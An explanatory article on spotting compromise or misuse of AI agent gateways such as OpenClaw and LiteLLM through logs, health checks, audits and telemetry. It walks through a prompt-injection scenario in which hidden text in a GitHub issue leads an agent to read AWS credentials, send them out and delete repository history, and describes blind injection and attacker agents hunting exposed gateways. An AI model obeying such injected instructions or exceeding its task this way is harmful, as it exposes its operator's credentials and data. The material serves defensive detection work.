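# Detecting a compromised AI agent gateway from its logs and telemetry

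## What an agent gateway is and how it can be compromised

An agent gateway is a long-running service that connects an AI model to chat channels, tools, files and credentials. It receives messages from services such as WhatsApp or Slack, passes them to the model, and carries out the actions the model requests, such as running a command or reading a file. Each of these actions is a tool call. The operator is the person or team that runs the gateway and is responsible for it. OpenClaw, a widely used gateway, is an open-source agent that people host on their own machines and connect to their personal accounts.

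A gateway holds credentials for every system it connects to, so an intruder who gets into it can gain access to many systems at once. A gateway is compromised when someone without authority controls it, its host machine, its credentials or the agent's actions. Misuse means using the gateway for purposes the operator did not permit, and it does not require a break-in. For example, a colleague who is allowed to message the agent misuses the gateway by having the agent search through another colleague's files.

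### One message, from channel to reply

Suppose a developer asks an agent to summarise recent GitHub issues and update a project's documentation. The task comes from *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the security of agent systems. Suppose the developer sends the request over Telegram to an OpenClaw gateway.

The message arrives at a bot account, which the gateway logs in to with a secret string called a bot token. Anyone else who has the token can act as the bot. Slack and Discord have their own tokens, and for WhatsApp, OpenClaw keeps a credentials file on disk.

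Next the gateway checks the sender. According to OpenClaw's *Security* documentation as of late November 2026, most channels by default reply to an unknown sender with a pairing code and do not process the message. Groups must be on an allowlist. The check relies on the sender's chat account, so someone who stole the developer's unlocked phone would pass it.

Besides chat, the gateway can be reached through a control interface, which includes a browser panel and connections from other programs. Access to this interface normally requires a gateway token, a password or the identity of a paired device. OpenClaw's developers treat anyone who passes that check as a trusted operator of the whole gateway.

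After accepting the message, the gateway assigns it to a session (one continuing conversation) and loads the earlier exchanges from a transcript on disk. It finds the session by a "session key". Despite its name, this key is a routing label and grants no permission. People with separate sessions on one agent can all steer the same tools.

The gateway then calls the model by sending the model provider the message, the history, descriptions of the available tools, and a provider key or stored login. OpenClaw keeps these keys and logins in a file named `auth-profiles.json`. The provider charges the operator for every call that carries the key, whichever machine the call comes from.

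The model responds with a tool call, perhaps to fetch the issues from GitHub. The gateway checks the call against its policy and runs it. The credentials available at this step give the broadest access: the operating-system account that the gateway runs under, any GitHub token or cloud key that account can read, and a pairing token for each additional device on which the gateway may run commands. By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the host without requiring approval, which its developers describe as intentional for a gateway with a single trusted operator. The gateway then returns the result to the model, which may make more tool calls before it produces an answer.

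The reply goes out through the bot token again. By default, an agent with messaging tools can also write to other conversations and chat services, so a correct reply to the developer does not rule out a second message to someone else.

### Model gateways

A model gateway is a proxy that holds provider keys and routes applications' requests to AI models. The most popular open-source one is LiteLLM, which offers a single interface to more than 100 providers and lets an organisation manage its keys and budgets in one place. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) estimates that LiteLLM is present in about a third of cloud environments, based on data from the cloud security company Wiz. In the example above, LiteLLM could sit between OpenClaw and the provider. OpenClaw would present a key issued by LiteLLM, and LiteLLM would call the provider with the provider key. A master key controls LiteLLM itself.

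In principle, a model gateway only passes text back and forth, while an agent gateway acts on it, but the distinction is no longer clear. LiteLLM can connect models to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for such connections, and its administrators can give it Python code to run on the server. Shriki and a colleague found ways to exploit a default key or a missing login to run commands on the server with full privileges and steal credentials for the surrounding cloud account. LiteLLM has since patched the login and code-execution flaws. A compromised model gateway can therefore expose its operator to more than the cost of stolen model calls.

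### Exposure and scanning in 2026

An ordinary OpenClaw installation listens only on the loopback address, so only programs on the same machine can reach it. Container images listen more widely by default, and some operators deliberately open the control panel to the internet.

The number who did so rose fast. OpenClaw's first release with a control panel came out on 5 January 2026. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Censys, a company that scans the internet, saw two exposed panels six days later and 85,478 by 7 April. In October, *Companies are building with AI* (Sabin, 2026) gave a Censys figure of more than 54,000 but no date for the count, so it is hard to tell whether exposure has fallen since the spring. Across 44 AI-related products, Censys counted 164,088 exposed addresses in October 2025 and 267,915 in July 2026.

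An exposed panel may still require authentication. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 exposed instances on 31 January 2026, most of which required a token. Wiz tested 3,074 public LiteLLM instances and found that 9.6% accepted the default master key or required no login.

Attackers are looking for such servers. In November 2026, Moses, a chief information security officer at Amazon, reported on requests that Amazon's decoy servers had captured between 3 October and 5 November. The requests came from AI agents running on ARTEX, an open-source penetration testing framework. Some decoys posed as model providers, and the attackers' agents used them and sent them their working notes. According to Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026), the notes described a search for LiteLLM, One API, Dify and similar tools. The agents got in through default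 administrator credentials, unfinished installations and management pages without a login. They then extracted the provider keys, tested them and pooled the ones that worked.

The notes covered "hundreds of targets", but that figure comes from the attackers' own records and does not count confirmed thefts. Digital Matters does not list OpenClaw among the targeted tools, so the campaign is better evidence of danger to model gateways than to personal agents. *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (Boero, 2026) reported that Amazon's decoys recorded a rise of about 800% in attempted attacks on AI systems over six months, though attempts on decoys measure attackers' interest, not their success. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), an FBI notice of 5 December, describes campaigns using ARTEX and similar tools against many kinds of organisation since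 at least October.

### Logs, metrics and traces

Telemetry is the data that a running system emits about itself. It comes in three main forms, and the examples here are invented.

A log is a series of dated entries, one for each event:

`2026-12-01T09:14:07Z session=main tool=exec result=ok`

A metric is a number that the system measures repeatedly over time:

`tool_calls_total{tool="exec"} 412`

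A trace is the linked record of the steps in one request, and each step is a span:

`message received > model call 2.1s > exec 0.4s > model call 1.8s > reply sent`

The metric would show a sudden jump in commands but not who caused it. The log entry links one command to a session, and the trace links it to the message that triggered it. None of the three examples contains the text of the message or the command, so an operator needs the transcript, or telemetry that includes content, to see it.

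### Six routes to compromise or misuse

The most direct way to compromise a gateway is through its control interface. An intruder who has the gateway token, or finds a control panel with no login, can read conversations, instruct the agent and run commands on paired devices. The gateway accepts the token as valid, so a connection from an unfamiliar source is a more likely sign of intrusion than a failed login.

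An attacker who takes over the host gains more access, because channel tokens, provider keys and transcripts are all on the machine. OpenClaw's developers advise treating anyone who can modify the gateway's files as a trusted operator. Such a person can usually alter the gateway's logs too. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that attackers installed a cryptocurrency miner on decoy LiteLLM servers and searched the running process for the master key.

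Prompt injection is text in a message, page or file that an agent treats as an instruction, and an attacker doesn't need an account on any system to use it. Allowlists offer limited protection because they control who can trigger the agent but not everything the model reads. By default, OpenClaw still gives the model quoted replies and thread history from people who are not on the list.

Operators can compromise a gateway by installing a malicious plugin or skill. A plugin adds code to the gateway, and a skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, for a particular task. OpenClaw can pick up a changed skill file in the middle of a session, so its developers want operators to treat skill folders as trusted code. The gateway's own package can also contain malicious code. In October 2026 an attacker published a version of LiteLLM containing malware that collected credentials. *Popular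 AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that this version stayed on the Python package index for about two hours and that Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads. The attacker had gained access with a key that LiteLLM accidentally exposed in May and never revoked.

Thieves use stolen provider keys quickly. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the pseudonymous researcher hrbrmstr (2026) planted decoy Amazon credentials on fake servers. Over six days, one operation took 53 of them and tried each on Amazon's model service within ten seconds of stealing it. A thief with a real key calls the provider directly, so the gateway's logs don't record those calls.

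The last route is a harmful configuration change. In OpenClaw, the setting `gateway.controlUi.dangerouslyDisableDeviceAuth` switches off device identity checks for the control panel. An intruder might turn it on to keep access, or an operator might turn it on while fixing a fault and forget to turn it off. OpenClaw's configuration audit, which scans settings and file permissions for weaknesses, flags the setting in both cases. The audit does not detect intrusions, so the operator still has to find out who made the change and whether anyone has exploited it.

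Attacks often combine these routes, since an attacker who takes over the host also gets the provider keys, and an injected instruction can install a plugin. The right-hand column below is a judgement about where to look first.

| Route | What the intruder gains | Record likeliest to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Control interface | The operator's powers over the agent, its conversations and paired devices | Gateway log of connections and logins, especially new addresses or devices |
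| Host takeover | Every stored credential and transcript, and usually the power to edit local logs | Operating-system and network records, with copies kept off the host |
| Prompt injection | Use of the agent's tools, within the agent's permissions | Transcript, read beside the trace of tool calls |
| Malicious plugin or skill | Code or instructions running with the gateway's access | Installation history, file changes and outgoing connections |
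| Stolen provider key | Model use at the operator's expense, and anything else the key unlocks | The provider's usage and billing records |
| Configuration change | An easier way in by one of the other routes | Comparison of current settings with a saved copy |

### Why an injected instruction may trip no alarm

In the scenario that Chen and colleagues describe, one of the GitHub issues that the developer wanted summarised contains hidden instructions. The agent follows them and reads the developer's Amazon credentials file, sends the contents to an outside address and deletes the repository's history.

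The checks pass at each step of the message path. The developer is on the allowlist, the session is correct, and the provider key is valid. A few extra model calls add little to the bill. The policy lets the agent read files, run commands and use the network because ordinary work on a software project may need all of these. Nobody has guessed a password, and the gateway process keeps running because its normal job is to turn the model's requests into actions. Chen and colleagues conclude that the logs would contain only a sequence of legitimate-looking tool calls.

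Authentication controls who may send the gateway a request, but not which text in the model's context influences its next action. Here, a stranger's text did. OpenClaw's developers make the same distinction. They do not count prompt injection alone as an authentication bypass, and they usually close such reports unless the reporter demonstrates that an actual security boundary was bypassed.

The scenario is illustrative, but audits in 2025 found exploitable weaknesses in widely used coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The attack is detectable because the actions don't match the request, since updating documentation does not require Amazon credentials. An operator can see that mismatch only by comparing the request, the text of the issue and the details of each tool call. A log with only tool names and result codes would show a successful file read, network request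 and deletion, which many legitimate jobs also produce.

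## What a healthy status page proves

A healthy status page proves that the gateway passed certain tests when they last ran. Operators use these tests to decide when to restart a crashed process or stop sending work to one that can't handle it. The tests don't show who is using the gateway or what the agent has done, so a compromised gateway can pass them all.

### Liveness, startup and readiness checks

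A liveness check tests whether the process answers at all, and a readiness check tests whether it can accept work. OpenClaw also has a startup check, which tests whether the gateway has finished starting. Anyone who can reach the gateway over the network can call all three without logging in. A check that passes returns the web status code 200. The startup and readiness checks return 503, "service unavailable", when they fail, while a gateway that has stopped returns nothing. OpenClaw's *Health checks* gives these conditions:

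| Check | Address | Passes when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liveness | `/healthz` or `/health` | The gateway's web server answers | The process has stopped, or its web server is closed for a restart |
| Startup | `/startupz` or `/startup` | Helper services have started and the gateway has finished inspecting its agents' databases | Those steps are still running, or the gateway is finishing its current work before it shuts down |
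| Readiness | `/readyz` or `/ready` | The gateway can accept new chats, its required databases work and its configured channels are healthy | For example, WhatsApp has logged out, a required database has failed, or the gateway is replacing a plugin |

The liveness reply, `{"ok":true,"status":"live"}`, means only that the web server answered. The gateway can send it while still loading sessions, before it can process messages, and can keep sending it after a database failure has stopped all new work. OpenClaw tells operators to monitor readiness if they need to detect a gateway that is running but unable to work.

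When a working channel loses its connection, the readiness check continues to return 200 for up to two minutes while the channel reconnects. The detailed reply lists the channel as `degraded`, but remote callers must log in to see those details. A channel that receives no messages also passes, because OpenClaw does not treat silence as a fault. High CPU use alone does not change the result, so a cryptocurrency miner could slow the machine while the check still returns 200.

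A failed check usually indicates an ordinary fault. In an incident report, LiteLLM (2026) describes outages in April that involved no attacker. An unreachable database froze the proxy, typically for 30 to 120 seconds, so the liveness check timed out and Kubernetes, the system managing the servers, killed the process. Some failures still warrant asking whether an attacker caused them, such as a WhatsApp logout that nobody on the team can explain or a plugin replacement that nobody started. The readiness check can identify the failing part, but the operator needs the logs to find the cause.

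### What "ok" means in a health snapshot

The command `openclaw health` returns a snapshot of the gateway's channels, agents and stored sessions, with an `ok` field at the top. According to OpenClaw, `ok: true` means only that the gateway produced the snapshot. Messages may still be stuck in a queue, and the operator has to look for them in a separate field, `deliveryQueues.ingressPressure`. That field omits ordinary delays. A message appears there after at least eight attempts and a recorded error, or after a worker has held it for 30 minutes without renewing its claim.

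The snapshot may also be slightly old, because by default the command returns a cached copy that the gateway refreshes in the background. The `--verbose` option forces a live check. A monitoring page that turns green whenever `ok` is true shows that the gateway completed a report, even if the report contains problems.

Gateways use similar names for different tests. In OpenClaw, `/health` is the liveness check. In LiteLLM, `/health` normally sends a real test request to every model deployment that the caller's key can access, and each request uses a few tokens. According to LiteLLM's *Health Checks*, a call that doesn't name a model returns 200 even when every deployment is unhealthy. The monitor therefore has to read the counts in the reply or check one model by name, which returns 503 if no deployment of that model works. LiteLLM's separate liveness check tests no dependencies, and its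 readiness check covers the database connection.

LangWatch, which makes another model gateway, warns that none of the gateway's health endpoints tests the path a real request takes. It recommends sending a small model request on a schedule and raising an alert if the request fails. A successful request is better evidence of a working service than a liveness reply, but it would also succeed on a gateway that an intruder was using.

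### Which questions each tool can answer

Besides health checks, operators often rely on configuration audits and on performance dashboards, which chart metrics over time. The table compares what each of the three can show about an OpenClaw gateway.

| Operator's question | Health checks | Performance dashboards | Configuration audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it up? | Yes | Indirectly: new data stops arriving when it is down | Only in deep mode, which tries to contact the gateway |
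| Can it take work? | Yes, through the readiness check | Partly, through errors, waiting times and stuck sessions | No |
| Who is using it? | Barely: `openclaw status` shows recent sessions and recipients, but not whether the use was authorised | Partly: totals by agent and channel, and in some set-ups by chat | No, only who could use it under the current settings |
| What did it do? | No | Only in totals, such as the number of commands run | No |
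| Were its settings changed? | No | No, though an unfamiliar model or tool name may be a clue | Partly: risky current settings appear, but not who changed them or when |

The operator needs records of individual events to find out who used the gateway and what they did. OpenClaw's audit ledger, for example, lists runs and tool actions but not their content.

### What a performance dashboard can expose

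OpenClaw can supply a dashboard through an official plugin for Prometheus, a common system for collecting metrics, but the operator must install and enable the plugin first. OpenClaw's *Prometheus metrics* lists counters for tokens, cost in dollars, messages, tool calls, blocked tool calls and errors, among others. OpenClaw can also push metrics, traces and logs to an outside service, but only when both diagnostics and the relevant plugin are on, according to OpenClaw's *OpenTelemetry export*.

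These charts are good for spotting abuse that generates a lot of activity. Someone who uses the gateway for free model access will push up the token count, perhaps at hours when nobody on the team is working. An intruder who tries one forbidden tool after another will raise the number of blocked calls. A new automated job may increase the number of sessions. All of these increases can have innocent causes, so the operator needs to know what normal use looks like. A sudden unexplained rise is a good reason to check the logs.

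Mining often shows up as CPU use. Microsoft (2026) investigated real compromises of three AI systems, including Kestra, which runs automated workflows and where attackers installed a miner that used the host's processors. On an OpenClaw host, an operator can look for this in the control panel's Host CPU figure, which covers every process on the machine. The Gateway CPU figure leaves out subprocesses, so it would not include a miner running as a separate program. The Gateway figure counts fully occupied cores, while the Host figure is a percentage of all cores. On an otherwise idle eight-core machine, a miner using four cores would raise the Host figure to about 50% and could leave the Gateway figure near zero.

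Small thefts are much harder to see. The theft and deletion in the GitHub example could take as few as three tool calls. On a day with 412 ordinary calls, three more would raise the total by less than 1%.

OpenClaw's Prometheus data also omits details an investigator would want, including session identifiers, message text, tool inputs, file paths and hostnames. Omitting them protects privacy and keeps the number of data series manageable. OpenClaw counts tokens by agent and channel, but it counts tool calls by tool, without the channel. A chart could show that token use on Telegram rose in the same hour that the agent ran more commands, but not that a Telegram message caused the commands or who sent the message.

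A dashboard built on richer telemetry can show more. Grafana's *OpenClaw* (2026) is a template for gateways connected to WhatsApp and WeChat. It counts unique chats, which could reveal new conversations, and the operator can open the trace behind a recent message. By default it covers seven days and refreshes every 30 minutes, so it is better suited to noticing a trend than to catching a theft in progress.

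No gateway dashboard shows calls that an attacker makes directly to the provider with a stolen key. The operator can find these calls only by comparing the gateway's token counts with the provider's bill.

### Why an intruder may keep the service healthy

An intruder who wants free model access or use of the agent's connections to email, code or files needs the gateway to keep working. An outage would end that access and probably lead the operator to check the logs.

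There is a market for such access. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports on a campaign that the security company Pillar Security discovered. "LLMjacking" means using someone else's access to AI models without permission. In December 2025 and January 2026, decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions, about 972 a day. The criminals searched for exposed AI services, tested them and made money from the access. Anyone selling the access benefits when the service stays online.

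Other attackers use the systems themselves. Expert Insights' *Attackers Exploit Enterprise AI Infrastructure To Launch Cyber Attacks* (2026) describes how attackers took over decoys run by Zenity Labs, a security research group. They did so to attack third parties and support their own operations, and a working AI system is more useful for that, too, than a broken one.

In one of Microsoft's cases, attackers added hidden code to RAGFlow, a system that lets AI models answer questions from an organisation's documents. The code copied each model provider key when someone entered it in the settings, and it loaded again each time the service started. It also suppressed its own errors, so the user's settings would still save as usual if the copying failed. Microsoft found no sign of a miner, and neither a liveness check nor a CPU chart would have revealed the intrusion.

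Some intruders break things or use so many resources that the service slows down, so an outage can still be the first sign of an attack. But the absence of an outage doesn't show that the gateway is secure.

### The Wiz honeypot study

In a decoy experiment by Wiz, a built-in test reported success during the attack. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* analyses 90 days of telemetry from honeypots, which were decoys of LiteLLM, LangChain, Flowise, Ollama and other AI software. Unlike a production gateway, a honeypot has no real users, so its operator doesn't have to separate attacks from ordinary work.

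Wiz grouped the attacks into three patterns:

- **Attacks on tool connections.** Attackers exploited flaws in the way LiteLLM connects to outside tools through MCP. One flaw let them in without a valid login, and another let them run commands on the server.
- **Blind prompt injection.** Attackers sent AI agents instructions to run a command that would contact a server under the attackers' control. The contact confirmed that the agent had obeyed, even if its visible reply contained no sign of it. Wiz recorded the resulting activity but not the prompts, so the example prompt it published is a reconstruction.
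- **Attack methods adapted to AI software.** Besides searching LiteLLM's memory for the master key, attackers asked the proxy which model it was using, which would help them decide how to exploit it. On another decoy, an attacker hid a miner in a folder with the name that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses for its own settings.

The first group of attackers caused the misleading success message. LiteLLM lets users test a connection to an MCP server before saving it. For some servers, the test starts a program named in the connection settings and waits for a valid reply. The attackers supplied a program that downloaded and started a miner, then sent a valid reply, so LiteLLM reported a successful connection. The miner kept running in memory after the attackers' program had deleted the files, so a later search of the disk would have found little.

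The connection test correctly reported whether the program gave a valid reply, but it did not check what else the program did. Wiz points out that any tool has the same weakness if an attacker can reach a test that runs a command from the settings.

Microsoft thinks attackers likely used this flaw, together with a second one that let them bypass the login, in the LiteLLM compromise it investigated. The attackers stole credentials and prepared the host for mining.

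Wiz recommends recording which processes start other processes, because an AI server that suddenly opens a command shell is suspicious however the attacker got in. Microsoft gives similar advice. Both companies sell products that do this, so they have a commercial interest in the advice, but the LiteLLM case supports it. Wiz doesn't say how many attacks fell into each pattern, and the study didn't measure how often its product detects such attacks on busy servers or how many false alarms it raises.

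### What the security audit and doctor examine

The command `openclaw security audit` looks for settings that would make a break-in easier or more damaging. OpenClaw presents it as a way to check whether an installation still matches the safe defaults. OpenClaw's *Running the security audit* advises operators to run it after any configuration change and before exposing the gateway to a network.

The audit checks whether strangers can message the agent and which tools they could reach through it. It also checks for network exposure, weak passwords, files that other users can read, and plugins that load without an allowlist. Some checks find protections that do less than the operator might expect, such as a sandbox (an isolated environment for running commands) that is configured but switched off.

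Each finding has an identifier and a severity. In OpenClaw's *Security audit checks*, `gateway.bind_no_auth` is critical because it means other machines can reach the gateway without a shared password or token. Other findings describe deliberate choices. The warning `tools.exec.security_full_configured` appears when the agent may run any command on the host, which is OpenClaw's default. Neither finding is evidence of an attack.

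By default, the audit reads only configuration and files. According to OpenClaw's *Security CLI*, the `--deep` option also tries to contact the running gateway, runs any security checks that plugins supply, and scans plugin and skill code for suspicious patterns. The code scan is the closest the audit comes to looking for an attacker's work. It covers up to 500 source files in each plugin or skill and skips files larger than 1 MiB. A `scan_truncated` warning means some files went unchecked. The default audit also compares installed plugins with the installation records, but a mismatch could come from tampering or an ordinary manual update.

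Operators can hide audit findings they have accepted, but the audit then displays a notice, `security.audit.suppressions.active`, which they cannot hide. An unexpected notice is worth investigating, because an agent that can run commands without approval may be able to change the list of hidden findings.

OpenClaw's *Doctor* describes `openclaw doctor` as a "repair and migration tool". OpenClaw's *What doctor checks* lists checks for outdated settings, damaged session data, expired model logins, port conflicts and problems with the background service. The command also gives some security warnings, such as one about a channel that accepts direct messages from anyone, but it refers operators to the security audit for the full list.

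Doctor's checks on paired devices may be the most useful for finding an intruder. Doctor reports pairing requests that await approval, requests for wider permissions, and devices whose identity no longer matches the approved record, according to OpenClaw's *Gateway, service, and security checks*. A request that nobody on the team made is worth investigating. However, if an intruder has tricked someone into approving a device, the device's records may be consistent and doctor may have nothing to report.

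Both commands have a `--fix` option, but neither version removes an intruder. The audit's version closes some open group chats and tightens file permissions. It doesn't remove plugins or change passwords or keys, so a stolen token keeps working. Doctor's version restarts a managed gateway even when nothing needs repair. A restart resets the Prometheus counters, which are held in memory, so an operator who suspects a break-in should save the evidence before running doctor with `--fix`.

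### Why a clean audit cannot clear the past

Suppose an operator turns off the control panel's device identity checks on Monday to fix a fault. On Tuesday, an intruder connects with a leaked gateway token and copies the provider keys and several conversations. The operator turns the checks back on on Wednesday. An audit on Thursday correctly finds that the checks are on, even though the intruder still has the keys.

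Many intrusions never require a bad setting. The audit can report that a gateway token is too short, but it cannot detect whether someone has stolen a long one. Prompt injection can work through tools that the operator deliberately allowed. An intruder who controls the host could also change the audit program so that it reports no problems.

OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* tells operators to stop the gateway, limit access and replace the credentials after a suspected compromise. They should then examine the logs, transcripts and recent configuration changes before running the audit again to confirm that no critical findings remain. This order is suitable because the audit tests whether known weaknesses are still open, and operators need to check the logs and transcripts for signs that someone used them.

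## Choosing what to record

An OpenClaw gateway keeps some records by default and others only after the operator turns them on. Turning a record on does not recover earlier events, so the operator has to choose what to record before an incident.

The table lists the main records, with OpenClaw's defaults.

| Record | Contents | Default state | Location | Retention | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
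| Log file | Warnings, errors and routine events | On | `/tmp/openclaw/` | 24 hours | Quick, successful requests to the control interface |
| Transcripts | Messages, tool calls and their results | On | One database per agent | 30 days or more for most chats | Activity outside agent sessions |
| Audit ledger | Which runs and tool calls took place | Partly on | `state/openclaw.sqlite` | 30 days, up to 100,000 rows | What each tool call did |
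| Approvals | People's decisions on approval requests | On | A separate database table | 30 days | Actions that needed no approval |
| Exported traces | The steps in each request, with times and outcomes | Off | The system that receives them | Set by that system | Text of messages and commands |
| Exported metrics | Totals over time | Off | The system that receives them | Set by that system | Individual events |
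| Reverse-proxy log | Web requests that pass through the proxy | Absent unless the operator runs a proxy | The proxy's host | Set on the proxy | What the agent did |

### The log file

OpenClaw writes one log file a day, with a JSON object (a set of named values) on each line. According to OpenClaw, a line can include the host name, message, agent, session and channel. At the default level of detail, `info`, the gateway also logs each request it makes to a model provider, recording the model, response status and time taken. These lines are useful for checking a provider's bill.

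The file's main weakness is that OpenClaw deletes dated log files after 24 hours, so an operator who returns on Monday morning will not find Friday's file. A busy gateway may lose entries sooner, because OpenClaw starts a new file at 100 MB and keeps at most five older ones.

The default log also leaves out much of what an intruder could do through the control interface. According to OpenClaw's *Logging*, the gateway normally prints only failed requests, malformed requests and those that take at least 50 milliseconds. Someone with a stolen token could read a list of conversations in 20 milliseconds without the request appearing in the log. Setting the log level to `debug` or `trace` captures the missing requests but also adds the text of WhatsApp messages to a file in a temporary folder.

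### Transcripts: SQLite or JSONL?

According to OpenClaw's *Session state on disk*, each agent's live transcripts are now in a SQLite database, which is an ordinary file at `~/.openclaw/agents/<agentId>/agent/openclaw-agent.sqlite`. An older copy of OpenClaw's *Logging* instead describes transcripts as JSONL files, which are text files with one JSON object per line.

The JSONL files in an agent's `sessions` folder are now either leftovers from older versions or archives, so an empty folder is normal on a current installation and is not evidence that someone deleted the transcripts.

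OpenClaw archives ordinary chats after 30 days without activity but keeps their text, according to its *Store maintenance and retention*. OpenClaw deletes sessions from automated work. Each agent also has a 10 GB disk budget, and OpenClaw starts clearing old history when an agent exceeds it.

When a scheduled job runs in its own session, OpenClaw removes that session after only 24 hours by default, although it keeps a history of the runs for seven days. If an intruder plants a job that runs once and then stops, the operator may have only a day to read the full conversation in its usual place. Raising `cron.sessionRetention` gives the operator longer.

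Before OpenClaw deletes a chat, it saves a compressed copy of the text, both in the database and as a file with `.deleted.` and the time in its name. By default these copies have no age limit, but OpenClaw can remove them to stay within its disk budget. An intruder who deletes a chat through OpenClaw may therefore leave a complete copy behind, but one who controls the host can delete that too.

### What the audit ledger records

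The audit ledger is a single index of activity across all the agents on a gateway. An operator can use it to find out which agent ran, when it ran, which tools it used and how each call ended. OpenClaw's *Audit history* describes three groups of events and a separate identity record:

| Record | Default state | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | On | The start and end of each run |
| Tool actions | On | The start and end of each tool call |
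| Messages | Off | Accepted incoming messages and the outcome of each outgoing one |
| Execution identity | Off | Who or what started a run, and how the request arrived |

The ledger contains no prompts, message text, tool arguments, tool results, file names, web addresses or command output. This makes it safer to share than a transcript, but it is still sensitive because session keys can contain a chat account's identifier, and the timestamps alone can show when someone works.

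OpenClaw limits the ledger to 100,000 rows, and queries return nothing older than 30 days. Each run and each tool call writes one row when it starts and one when it ends, so a run with five tool calls writes 12 rows. The ledger has room for about 8,333 such runs, or 278 a day for 30 days.

Above that rate, the row limit shortens the period that the ledger covers. At 1,000 such runs a day, the ledger would hold a little over eight days of records. Few personal agents are likely to reach the limit, but a shared gateway with frequent scheduled jobs could.

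Message events are worth turning on despite the extra rows. In the GitHub example, the injected instructions could also have told the agent to message a stranger. The ledger would then record the outgoing message with a code for its recipient. OpenClaw calculates this code from the recipient's identifier and a secret key, so the same recipient always has the same code on one installation, and a new code shows that the agent has written to someone new.

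The setting has two active values, `direct` and `all`. With `direct`, OpenClaw records a message only if it can prove that the conversation is one-to-one, and some channels don't provide enough information for that. For detecting misuse, `all` is the better choice:

`openclaw config set logging.audit.messages all`

`openclaw config set logging.audit.executionIdentity true`

According to OpenClaw's *Audit records*, these settings take effect without a restart. An older page says a restart is required, so operators of earlier versions should restart the gateway after changing them.

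The second command turns on execution identity, which helps the operator find out who started a run. OpenClaw can record a code for the sender of a chat message or for a user with a personal profile on the gateway. But it cannot identify a person who connects with a shared token or password, and it labels those runs `unattributed`. If a thief steals the operator's gateway token, the thief's runs and the operator's get the same label.

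### Why a missing row proves nothing

OpenClaw warns that "Absence of a row proves nothing" in its event database. The gateway queues each event and keeps working while another part of the program writes it to the database, so that a slow disk cannot hold up the agent. The tradeoff is that a full queue, a storage fault or a crash can lose events.

Other activity never reaches the ledger at all:

- The gateway may reject an incoming message before it accepts it for processing.
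- A plugin may send a message through its own code and bypass the delivery system that the ledger covers.
- An outside agent program connected to OpenClaw may carry out actions without reporting them.

The command `openclaw agent exec` creates another gap. It runs an agent in a temporary folder and, by default, deletes the folder afterward, along with the audit evidence. An intruder with command-line access to the host could use it to run an agent without leaving rows in the gateway's ledger.

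A ledger entry showing that the agent ran a command at three in the morning is a solid lead, but because of these limits, something may have happened even on a night with no entries. OpenClaw recommends an external system for anyone who needs a complete archive.

A tool call with the status `succeeded` finished without an error, but its row in the ledger does not show whether anyone with authority wanted it.

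### One tool call, field by field

Suppose the agent in the GitHub example uses `exec`, the tool that runs commands, to read the developer's Amazon credentials. The table shows an invented ledger row for the end of that call, with some of the fields from OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol ledger RPCs*.

| Field | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| `occurredAt` | 1 December 2026, 09:14:07 UTC | When did this happen? |
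| `sequence` | `48213` | Where does it come in the order of recorded events? |
| `agentId` | `main` | Which agent made the call? |
| `sessionKey` | `agent:main:main` | Which conversation did the call belong to? |
| `runId` | `8c69f72e` | Which other calls were part of the same task? |
| `toolName` | `exec` | Which tool did the agent use? |
| `toolCallId` | `b41d07` | Which earlier row marks the start of this call? |
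| `action` | `tool.action.finished` | Is this the start or the end of the call? |
| `status` | `succeeded` | Did the call work, fail or run into a policy block? |
| `redaction` | `metadata_only` | Does the row contain any content? |

The row shows which task and conversation the call belongs to, but it doesn't contain the command. The operator has to look up the session in the transcript, where the tool call would include `cat ~/.aws/credentials`.

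An exported trace would add the command's length and exit code, but by default not its text. These details are of little help here because `cat ~/.aws/credentials` and the harmless `git log --oneline -n 5` are both 22 characters long and both return exit code 0 when they succeed.

To judge the call, an investigator would also want to know who sent the request, what the model had just read and which outside address the agent contacted afterwards. The execution identity may show who sent the request, and the transcript shows what the model read. The address may appear in a later command, but network records are better evidence that the agent connected to it.

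### Approvals

OpenClaw keeps people's decisions on approval requests in a separate table for 30 days. It saves them directly instead of through the queue that can lose ledger rows, so they are more dependable than the ledger. The records distinguish "allow once" from "allow always". They also distinguish refusals from requests that expired or had no route to a reviewer. An "allow always" decision that nobody on the team remembers making deserves prompt attention.

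However, the table covers only requests that OpenClaw sent to an operator for approval. By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the host without asking, so the theft in the GitHub example would leave no approval record. To get this evidence, an operator has to require approval for risky commands beforehand.

### Reverse-proxy logs

A reverse proxy is a server that receives web requests and passes them to the gateway. Operators often put one in front of a control panel that people use over a network. Proxies can usually log the time, source address, requested page and response code of each request. Operators should check which fields their proxy records and how long it keeps them, since both depend on the product and its settings.

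A proxy is most useful when it also logs people in. In the setup described in OpenClaw's *Trusted proxy auth*, the proxy checks each user's account and adds the user's name to the request. OpenClaw accepts the name only if the request comes from an approved proxy address. The operator can then see whose account opened the control panel, which isn't possible with a shared token.

This arrangement makes the proxy the main barrier, because people who log in through it can open the panel without a paired device. OpenClaw advises against this arrangement if any route to the gateway bypasses the proxy. The proxy also wouldn't log requests that took such a route.

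Even a complete proxy log contains little about what the agent did. The control panel communicates over one long connection, which a proxy typically logs as a single request. Chat messages may reach the gateway without passing through the proxy.

### Exporting traces and metrics

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for collecting telemetry and sending it to other systems. An OpenClaw operator can use it to copy records off the host and keep them longer than the gateway does. Once the operator enables the plugin and turns on export, OpenClaw sends traces and metrics by default, but it sends logs only if a separate setting is on.

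AAIF, the Agentic AI Foundation, describes an agent trace as a tree, with model calls and tool calls beneath the run that made them. OpenClaw's spans could produce a simplified trace like this for the credentials theft:

```
openclaw.run               channel=telegram  outcome=completed
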